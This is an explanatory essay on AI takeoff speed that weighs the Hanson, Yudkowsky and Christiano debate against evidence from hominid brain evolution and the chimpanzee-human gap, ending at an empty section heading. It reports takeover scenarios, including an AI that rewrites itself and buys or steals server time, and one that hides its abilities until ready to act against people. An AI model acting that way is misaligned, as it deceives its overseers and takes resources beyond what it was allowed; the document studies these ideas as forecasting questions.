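# Hominid Evolution and Past Technological Progress as Evidence About AI Takeoff Speed

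## What takeoff theories claim and why the past is used to test them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Theories of takeoff try to predict how long that period will last and what the world will look like during it. Most start from the observation that people improve AI by thinking, so an AI that thinks well enough could take over that work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each improved AI would carry out the next round of improvements. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so people on every side of the question have looked for evidence in older records, including those of the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy and the history of computer chips.

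The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which most of them date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good wanted this to happen soon, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival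 depends on building such a machine early.

Good's argument depends heavily on the word "unquestionably". Even if the machine can design a better machine, his definition leaves open how much better, how long the work takes, and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", the claim that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this quantity the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

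### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky distinguishes the possible answers using a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. For minds, k is the size of the improvement that one unit of improvement leads to in the next round. Suppose engineers raise an AI's ability by 100 units on some scale, and the AI then uses each gain to find the next.

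| Round | Gain, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0.5 | Gain, k = 1.5 | Total, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | 25 | 175 | 225 | 475 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 187.5 | 337.5 | 812.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 193.8 | 506.3 | 1,318.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 196.9 | 759.4 | 2,078.1 |

The gain in round n is 100 × kⁿ. If k is below 1, the total stays below 100/(1 − k), which is 200 for k = 0.5, however many rounds the AI runs. If k is above 1, the formula sets no limit on the total, and something outside it, such as a shortage of hardware, has to end the growth. A value only slightly above 1 gives steady compound growth, with gains doubling about every fourteen rounds at k = 1.05.

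None of this determines the speed in calendar time, because k does not measure how long a round lasts. If each round needs a new chip factory and takes two years, five rounds at k = 1.5 raise the total in the table about twentyfold, from 100 to 2,078, in a decade. If each round consists of rewriting software and takes a week, the same growth takes five weeks. Yudkowsky calls returns "prompt" if an AI can reinvest them quickly, without waiting for factories. He then describes three stances.

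Yudkowsky calls the case where k is below 1 the intelligence fizzle. Most interesting tasks in computer science require exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance, because the number of possibilities to search is exponentially large and the easy finds soon run out. On this view, an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets back log(w), and reinvesting that return yields only log(w + log(w)). If w is a million and the logarithms are base ten, the first return is 6, and reinvesting it raises the figure to about 6.000003. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human workers cost less. Chipmakers stop building new factories because faster chips achieve so little, and life goes on mostly as before.

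A k slightly above 1 gives "intelligence combustion". World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, neither collapsing nor exploding, as people have kept making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds. Holders of this view see no reason why moving from human brains to computers should change that pattern. They also argue that any single AI will be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so AI progress will come mainly from the whole economy's work on AI and only in small part from one system's work on itself. They therefore expect growth to speed up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson still expected growth to become very fast, predicting that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

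The third stance, with prompt k far above 1, is the intelligence explosion proper, which Yudkowsky defends. Its supporters point out that hominid evolution seems not to have needed exponentially more selection for each further gain in ability. They add that people could never use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI could make all of these kinds of improvements to itself. In this scenario, the first AI whose self-improvements keep producing further gains rewrites its own software, buys or steals time on large numbers of servers, and uses the resulting intelligence to invent technology to build itself faster processors.

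Yudkowsky calls the stances points along a spectrum that compresses several variables into one, and he concedes that critics can dispute the steps from each argument to its scenario. Another difficulty is that k may not be fixed. It could start above 1 and fall below it once the AI has made the easy improvements, so an explosion could begin and then stop at a level that nobody could have predicted from the early rounds. More recent treatments separate the question of whether an explosion starts from the question of how far it goes. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, a doubled population of digital researchers finds improvements that allow the population to double again. Estimates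 from past algorithmic research allow for less than a doubling in quality, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance of more. How soon such a loop would run into other constraints needs a separate estimate.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

Much of the argument since 2013 has been about what happens just before the most powerful systems arrive. In a fast takeoff, which lasts days to months, AI has little large-scale effect on the economy beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, which lasts years, weaker AI transforms the economy first. Gradual takeoff is more commonly called "slow takeoff", which causes some confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions the research group AI Impacts lists, used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. He would have called many of today's "slow" takeoffs moderate.

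In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. In 2013 Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* set out his side more systematically. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived some of Hanson's arguments for gradual takeoff and added new ones. On 14 September 2021 he and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server to find out where they disagreed. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) also includes Yudkowsky's running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay. Their positions are closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano still gives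 a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Christiano's essay also supplied the test that most people now use to distinguish the two kinds of takeoff. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. A gradual takeoff would therefore include some years of unprecedented growth before growth became even faster. Christiano expects this, and also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, because whoever can build a transformative system could have built a slightly worse but still powerful one a little earlier.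 *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, illustrates this with AI research: if a coding assistant does 1% of the work of making a new AI, some later system may do 5% and another 50% before one does all of it.

A takeoff can pass this test and still feel abrupt to the people in it. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can do any work that humans do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. AI alone therefore almost doubled the economy over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This counts as gradual, even though AI output rose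 from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the takeoff counts as fast, because the total first doubles in a year that starts with AI output at only 12.5, and over the preceding four years it has risen by only about an eighth. On these assumptions, the line between fast and gradual is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's test as well as his forecast. In 2021 he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of extremely fast growth in between. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling. Part of his case doesn't depend on how AI abilities grow. Regulators can keep self-driving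 cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and an AI that plans to act against people has reason to hide its abilities until it is ready. In either case, abilities could climb smoothly while output stayed flat. This seems to be a real limitation of Christiano's test. It measures AI's effect on the economy, so a takeoff could fail it because adoption was slow, even without a jump in the technology.

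People care about takeoff speed mostly because it determines how much warning they would have. If takeoff is gradual, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues, people will clearly see that something enormous is happening before it turns catastrophic. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to get involved, though no single actor would control the outcome. If takeoff is fast, respectable people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers would need to have worked out how to make it safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built it first would hold most of the control. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore put more effort into governments and companies, while someone who expects a fast one should put more into finishing the technical work early.

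Warning helps only if people act on it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. In 2021 he gave the example of Covid, when rich countries that had most of the vaccine they needed did not rush to build more factories. A gradual takeoff is not obviously safer either, since the world would keep changing after people made their plans for it.

### Three ways to use the past

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano each use history differently in their arguments, so an objection to one use often does not apply to the others.

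The simplest way to use the past is to extrapolate, which means continuing a trend beyond the range of the data. In 2008, Yudkowsky had no problem with extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent AI, because human engineers had produced the trend and would no longer be doing the work.

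The outside view, a close relative of extrapolation, forecasts from a class of similar past cases without modelling the details of the present one. For example, someone might expect a kitchen renovation to overrun because most renovations do, whatever the builder has scheduled. This works well for renovations because everybody agrees on what the similar cases are, but people disagree about which cases are similar to AI. One person compares it with computers, which took decades of piecemeal invention to become useful, and another with the atomic bomb, which went in a day from impossible to capable of destroying a city. Participants call this exchange "reference class tennis", and both sides of the debate engage in it.

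History can also be used to test a theory through retrodiction, which means deriving already known data from the theory. Getting those data wrong counts against it. When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford before their 2008 debate, Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth rates that economists had already observed. Yudkowsky recalled being surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. He thought it was strong enough to support "things should speed up here" but too weak to predict by how much. People have disagreed ever since about whether that reply fairly describes what such a theory can do or avoids the test.

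Yudkowsky prefers to use history more indirectly. He wants to learn from it about microfoundations, the underlying causes that produce a visible trend and should stay the same when conditions change. In 2013 he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on cognitive investment and state which curves it thinks history has ruled out. Often a historical record can only put a bound on such a curve. On Yudkowsky's reading, human history sets a lower bound on how fast an AI could progress. People achieved exponential growth with brains that they could not enlarge or rewrite, so an AI free of that restriction should do better. This inference assumes that the AI's problems are no harder than the ones people faced. If people have already made the easy discoveries, an AI that starts where they left off faces harder ones, and the human pace is no longer a lower bound on its own.

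## The growth of hominid brains

The oldest evidence in the takeoff debate comes from fossil skulls. Brains do not fossilise, but the space inside a skull is a good guide to brain size. In the human lineage, that space has roughly tripled over the past three million years. Yudkowsky takes this growth as a sign that natural selection could keep improving minds without each improvement being far harder to make than the last. People in the debate usually use "hominids" to mean humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, a group biologists now call "hominins".

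### Brain volumes in the fossil record

The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall compiled the averages below (Tattersall 2023, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*). For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages about 405 ml.

| Species | Approximate age | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 | 4 |
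| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.6 million years | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 years | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | tens of thousands of years | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |
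| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 years | 426 | 1 |

These numbers are less precise than they look. Researchers estimated the brain volume of one skull from Java at 870 ml by measuring a cast of it in water, and at 959 ml by scanning it. Specialists also disagree about which fossils belong to which species, and most of the early averages are based on a few skulls.

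Brains did not grow in every lineage either. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* had brains little larger than a chimpanzee's when other hominids had brains more than twice as large. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* concludes from fossil teeth and skull that *Homo floresiensis* probably descended from *Homo erectus* or a close relative, which had a brain about twice as large. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) reconstructed the ancestry of 60 living and extinct primate species and found that brains had generally grown but had shrunk along several branches.

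### Steady, stepped or accelerating

How steady the growth of hominid brains looks depends partly on how finely one divides the fossil record. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering the past 3.2 million years. A single line fitted to all of them shows brain size doubling about every 1.7 million years on average. But when Gingerich groups the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, which is about as precisely as anyone can date them, four phases appear. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until near the end of the Ice Age. With intervals of 50,000 years, he can no longer distinguish the two periods of growth from random change.

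In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) fitted six statistical models to skulls between 3.2 and 0.5 million years old, and gradual growth fitted best by a wide margin. Average brain size can rise because brains grow within a lineage, because a larger-brained species appears, or because a smaller-brained one dies out. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the total increase if the researchers divided the fossils into few species and 64% if into many.

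Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that relative brain size rose over time within species, and rose faster in later species than in earlier ones. They used 285 skulls, allowed for differences in body mass and repeated the analysis on a thousand possible family trees. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports acceleration. Its best model, in which brains grew at an increasing rate relative to bodies, fit the data better than a steady-growth model by almost six points on a standard score, where a gap of less than two means little.

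Tattersall disagrees. He thinks that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species, and that brain size in Africa showed no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Some of the disagreement is about which species the fossils belong to. In Java, for instance, later skulls are larger than earlier ones, but this is a trend within *Homo erectus* only if the youngest and largest of them belong to that species. Body size is another complication, since *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* links much of the growth more than 500,000 years ago to larger bodies. Most important for the question of takeoff, none of these analyses finds that growth faded as brains got larger, at least before the end of the Ice Age.

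The later trend is less clear. Tattersall's averages fall by about 11% between late Ice Age people and people today. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that the decline was rapid and happened only in the last 3,000 to 5,000 years. They attributed it to larger populations and cooperative intelligence, and compared it with changes in the brains of social insects such as ants. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reassessed the data and could not detect a decline in that period. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Villmoare works, noted that more than half of the 987 skulls came from the last hundred years. According to Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, a proper test would also need samples matched to each region,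 because farming and complex societies arose at different times in different places. DeSilva and colleagues (2023) stood by their result and pointed out that researchers had been reporting some recent shrinkage since at least the 1930s.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Volume is only a rough guide to what a brain can do. The African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has three times as many neurons. But in *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum. They tentatively connect this concentration with the animal's senses and movement.

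Adjusting for body size doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure, the encephalization quotient, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in an order that doesn't match their abilities. The expected size is also uncertain. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, compared 4,679 animal species and found that the relationship between brain and body size is curved on logarithmic axes, not straight as biologists had long assumed.

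Counting neurons gives a clearer comparison among primates. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues report that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain is also typical of primates. The total number of neurons is unusual, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and its number of neurons may explain much of human cognitive ability. Some proportions do differ. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old figures that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's.

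### From larger brains to returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky asks how much ability hominids gained for a given amount of natural selection. If returns diminished so steeply that each step in ability took ten times as much selection as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the dates he uses, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one 1.8 million.

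An obvious objection is that these species are just convenient labels, and nobody has shown that the two steps were equally large. Yudkowsky's answer is impressionistic. He thinks the evidence of tools, campfires and throats shaped for speech looks like steady or slightly accelerating progress, as does a graph of brain sizes. Tattersall's averages support him on brain size, though the argument depends on comparing abilities, not volumes. The brain grew by a factor of about 1.85 between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo ergaster*, in a little under two million years, and by a factor of about 1.8 between *Homo ergaster* and late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, in roughly one and a half million.

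Yudkowsky also makes an argument based on how much energy brains use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle, the immune system or children. Selection should shift energy towards whichever use leads to the most surviving offspring, until an extra unit of energy would bring the same benefit in every use.

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same thinking with less energy, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough might buy efficient bulbs and spend less on lighting. If more thinking is still valuable, selection should favour a larger brain, because each unit of brain tissue now brings more benefit for the energy it uses. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.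 More efficient lighting, for example, can increase the total amount people spend on lighting.

Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms must have raised the fitness return on brain tissue until the balance settled at a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. (Tattersall's averages put the ratio at 3.3 for people today and 3.7 for people of the late Ice Age.) This requires that, during most of hominid evolution, larger brains thought noticeably better and better thinking led to noticeably more offspring. Even if thinking was valuable, a bottleneck could have prevented this. If one part of the brain scales badly, saving neurons elsewhere doesn't make a larger brain worthwhile.

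The effect may also have reinforced itself. A better algorithm is worth more to a larger brain, just as a 1% improvement is worth more to a company with a turnover of a billion dollars than to one with a turnover of ten million. Yudkowsky notes that such feedback loops usually die down, but hominid brains kept growing.

He also argues from the absence of rivals. If the first steps towards intelligence were easy and later ones very hard, other species should have had time to take the easy steps while the leading species struggled with the hard ones. Chimpanzees, for example, might have developed a simple form of language while hominids were slowly working towards grammar. Many species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has taken over the "poison niche", but only one species today has human intelligence.

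This argument seems weaker than the argument from cost. Several species of hominid lived side by side for most of the past two million years, and Tattersall finds that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia. So the leading species had close competitors until *Homo sapiens* displaced them. Yudkowsky's argument still holds for chimpanzees, which never began to catch up.

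### Stronger selection and the mathematics of mutations

Years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. As hominids did more with their brains, they probably competed more through them, which would have strengthened selection on intelligence. Yudkowsky considers a case where this selection became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. The last 1.8 million years could then contain as much selection on brains as all of earlier animal history, and returns per unit of selection could have been falling the whole time.

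Yudkowsky accepts that selection on intelligence almost certainly increased. He therefore does not claim that returns were rising, since constant returns and increasing selection would also make brain growth gradually speed up. But he thinks there are limits to what stronger selection can do. If gene variant B is useful only to animals that already have variant A, then A has to become common before selection can favour B, and both have to become common before selection can favour a variant that depends on both. Complex machinery therefore evolves through many successive rounds. He uses this to explain why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on them was intense.

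His main reply uses a standard result from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation raises the average fitness of its carriers by a fraction s. Most such mutations disappear by chance while rare. The probability that one spreads through the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 2 × 11.51/0.03, or about 768 generations. The table below gives the results for smaller advantages, assuming 25 years per generation. Its last column shows the probability of spreading multiplied by the size of the advantage, or 2s², scaled so that the 3% case equals 1.

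| Advantage s | Probability of spreading | Generations to spread | Years to spread | Expected gain per new mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 19,000 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 | 190,000 | 1/100 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 76,753 | 1.9 million | 1/10,000 |

If improving a mind had become so hard that each helpful mutation brought a tenth of the earlier advantage, the expected gain from each new mutation would have fallen by a factor of a hundred, and evolution would have nearly stopped. Yudkowsky concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that the mental gap between chimpanzees and humans is small, that a huge amount of selection went into producing it, and that fitness returns per mutation fell steeply along the way. He thinks that even a hundredfold speedup in human genetic change since the beginning of agriculture, which he had recently seen claimed, would leave no room for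 steeply falling returns.

The mathematics is stronger evidence against a collapse in returns than against a moderate decline. Even mutations with an advantage of 0.3% spread in about 190,000 years, and hominids had several million years. A growing population would also have supplied more mutations, making up for some of the loss.

Fossils offer a partial check on how strong selection was. Du and colleagues calculated that selection of typical strength, if it always favoured larger brains, would enlarge them by a factor of about 1.2 every 300,000 years. Growth within lineages was slower in every interval they examined except one, between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago. They infer that selection favoured larger brains on average but was intermittent, with long periods of little change or random drift. So there is no sign of a thousandfold increase in selection for brain size. Selection on the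 brain's wiring could have been much stronger, but skull volumes would not reveal it.

### Fitness is not intelligence

The formulas also set a minimum for the advantage in offspring, but not for the improvement in thinking that produced it. Yudkowsky gives John von Neumann as an example of a large difference in intelligence that made little difference to fitness. Many people consider von Neumann the cleverest person who ever lived, and he had one child.

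The reverse would be more damaging to the argument. If everybody wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can bring a large reward. Competition for status within a group could have the same effect. Selection might then have continued to strongly favor smaller and smaller improvements in thinking, and brains would have kept growing even though real returns were falling. Yudkowsky concedes that, to whatever extent this kind of sexual selection took place, one should lower one's estimate of the returns that would carry over to an AI, because an AI trying to work out how proteins fold gets no extra reward for being slightly better at it.

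He doesn't say by how much, though he still thinks it takes a "baroque" reading of the record to find diminishing returns. The concession matters more because Püschel and colleagues found that growth accelerated. They note that this acceleration fits theories in which brain size and social life, culture, technology or language reinforced each other. Some of those feedback loops could have made intelligence more valuable without making it any easier to improve.

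González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, questions whether selection favoured larger brains at all. His mathematical model of development and evolution reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species, starting from a brain the size of an australopithecine's. In the model, brains expand because their size is genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles close to ovulation late in development, not because selection acts directly on brain size. This correlation appears when individuals face a difficult environment and, apparently, have cumulative culture. If hominid brains grew this way, their growth is not evidence that brain tissue brought a rising fitness return, which is the premise of the argument from the Jevons paradox. The model shows that this could have happened, but other causes could produce the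 same sizes. Yudkowsky's paper predates the model by eleven years and doesn't address it.

### Energy and childbirth

The cost argument assumes that brains grew because they became more useful, but they would also have grown if they had become easier to feed. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that diet seems to be the best predictor of brain size among primates, and describes cooking as a likely source of the extra energy human brains needed. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes face an energy limit that human ancestors escaped. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, a gorilla needs to eat for about eight hours a day to support a brain with roughly 30 billion neurons, while people support 86 billion with much less eating.

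This matters because Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms. He reasons that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. A shortage of food could also explain the delay. The brain may have had good enough algorithms all along and grown only when hominids had enough food to support a larger one, which would fit well with the evidence that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons.

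Yudkowsky's framework contains a partial answer. A hominid with more food could have used it to grow more muscle or raise more children. The fact that so much of it went to the brain suggests that brain tissue was still a good use of energy, even if better algorithms had not made it a better use than before. Cooking also doesn't fit the timing perfectly. The same account dates *Homo erectus*'s first use of fire to about 1.5 million years ago, shortly before the point when, in Gingerich's analysis, brains stopped growing for 800,000 years.

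Brains may not have grown even more because large heads make childbirth difficult. Yudkowsky considers this reason enough for the absence of people with triple-sized heads, even if such people would have been superintelligent. He therefore doubts that the fourfold growth in brain size can be used to put an upper limit on the returns to larger brains. However, some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Yudkowsky infers that heads were not already as large as childbirth allowed, and that there was no strong selection for larger brains in recent times.

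### When better thinking came with smaller brains

Tattersall's account looks like a direct counterexample to the argument from the Jevons paradox. He believes that *Homo sapiens* at first thought intuitively, much as other hominids did, so larger brains were better. In his view, people began to think in symbols around 100,000 years ago, probably after the invention of language. This was a better algorithm that needed less brain tissue, so large brains became a waste of energy and shrank. In the lighting example, this would be like people buying more efficient bulbs and then spending less on light.

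Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in a footnote, where he wrote that returns may have levelled off recently, so that gains in efficiency now reduce the total resources the brain uses. That would not mean that people had become less intelligent, or even that their intelligence had stopped growing. Both the shrinkage and Tattersall's explanation for it are uncertain, and the long delay between the new way of thinking and smaller brains also needs explaining. If Tattersall is right, though, the Jevons argument applies to earlier hominids but not to the period in which people's achievements grew fastest.

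The episode also shows that brain size is a weak predictor of ability. The first stone tools, made at least 2.6 million years ago, were a major advance, but Tattersall finds no accompanying growth in australopith brains. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* reports that the frontal cortex of this small-brained species differed in some features from the ancestral form. Among living people, brain size and measured IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain some of that correlation.

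Yudkowsky agrees that size is a poor measure and uses it mainly to infer what selection favored. He points out that von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the average size. A brain 25% larger than average does not automatically produce superintelligence either, since some people already have brains that large. The ability of extinct species cannot be measured directly, so the claim that hominid intelligence rose at a steady or increasing rate remains a judgement based on tools and bones. Estimating the total rise means comparing living humans with living chimpanzees and deciding how much of the difference to credit to language and culture.

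### A bound without a growth rate

Some conclusions hold despite these objections. If more hardware always brought logarithmic returns, so that ability rose by one unit with each tenfold increase in brain size, a human brain, at about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, would add only about half a unit. Anyone who holds this view has to accept either that humans are barely ahead of chimpanzees or that better algorithms account for most of the difference. Yudkowsky claims more cautiously that going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size on top of better algorithms. He takes this to support scenarios in which an AI makes large gains by acquiring computers that already exist.

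Estimating takeoff speed from the same evidence is much harder. Yudkowsky next imagines that improving minds is as hard as it was for natural selection, but that the mind now does the work itself. Let W be the total work that has gone into improving a mind and I the ability that results. Natural selection supplied the work from outside, but in the simplest model of a self-improving AI, the AI's own ability sets the rate of work, so dW/dt = I.

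The outcome then depends on how I varies with W. If I grows as the square root of W, ability rises by the same amount each year and there is no explosion. If I is proportional to W, so that I = cW, ability grows exponentially and doubles every ln(2)/c years. If I grows as the square of W, the equation gives infinite ability after a finite time. In practice, growth keeps accelerating until something else stops it.

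Yudkowsky's own reading of the hominid record requires only the proportional curve once he has allowed for stronger selection. In this model, that curve leads to steady exponential growth at a rate that depends on c. An AI's ability might double every few decades if c is small, or every few weeks if c is large. We cannot estimate c from fossil skulls, because no hominid ever redesigned its own brain, and c depends on how much an AI gains from its own work and how fast it can do that work.

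## The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The most discussed comparison in the takeoff debate is between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has few structures that a chimpanzee's lacks. Yet humans build nuclear power stations and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, so this difference arose quickly by the standards of earlier evolution. Supporters of fast takeoff argue that if a modest change to a brain had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI could too. AI developers can also make such changes quickly. Quadrupling the computing power behind a system takes money and perhaps some months, and rewriting its software may take less.

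Chimpanzees serve here as a stand-in for the common ancestor they share with humans, which probably had a brain of similar size. Humans did not descend from chimpanzees, which have been evolving for just as long. The gap also looks wider because every species in between is extinct. If species such as *Homo erectus*, which made hand axes, were still alive, we would probably see a series of steps. But the total difference between chimpanzees and humans would be the same, and people on both sides of the debate agree that it needs explaining.

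### What natural selection favoured

Christiano gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. AI researcher Richard Ngo, who examined it two years later in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because they were never selected for it, not because evolution had been selecting for usefulness and failed until humans appeared.

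The abilities a chimpanzee needs to survive overlap only a little with those needed to design tools, do science or add to what earlier generations knew. Christiano thinks this overlap is the only reason humans evolved at all. It would therefore not be surprising if some simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at science, since natural selection would hardly have favored them. As a species and its surroundings change, however, a trait that made no difference to survival can start to matter a great deal. It may then improve rapidly because the easy improvements are still available.

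Christiano gives two reasons why evolution could have failed to favour the skills that let humans take over the world, even though it always selects for fitness and humans are evidently very fit. First, natural selection cannot favour a skill today for the value it will have to distant descendants. Second, it acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who teaches a neighbour to make a better spear helps the whole band, but has few extra children as a result.

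Christiano concludes from this that, in general, whatever a process optimises tends to change continuously, while everything else can change abruptly. For example, the price and speed of mobile phones improved fairly steadily because manufacturers competed on both. The number of physical buttons fell from a dozen or more to almost none within a few years, because nobody cared about keeping it on a trend. Natural selection likewise did not optimise for usefulness to human civilisation, so that could change abruptly too. AI developers do care about usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve much more smoothly. He admits that a single AI system can suddenly acquire an ability during training, but doesn't think this happens to the field as a whole.

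If Christiano is right, an AI at the "chimpanzee stage" would be very different from a chimpanzee, because developers would have directed whatever intelligence it had towards paid work. He has said that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably beat people at both.

### How far the gap can shift a belief

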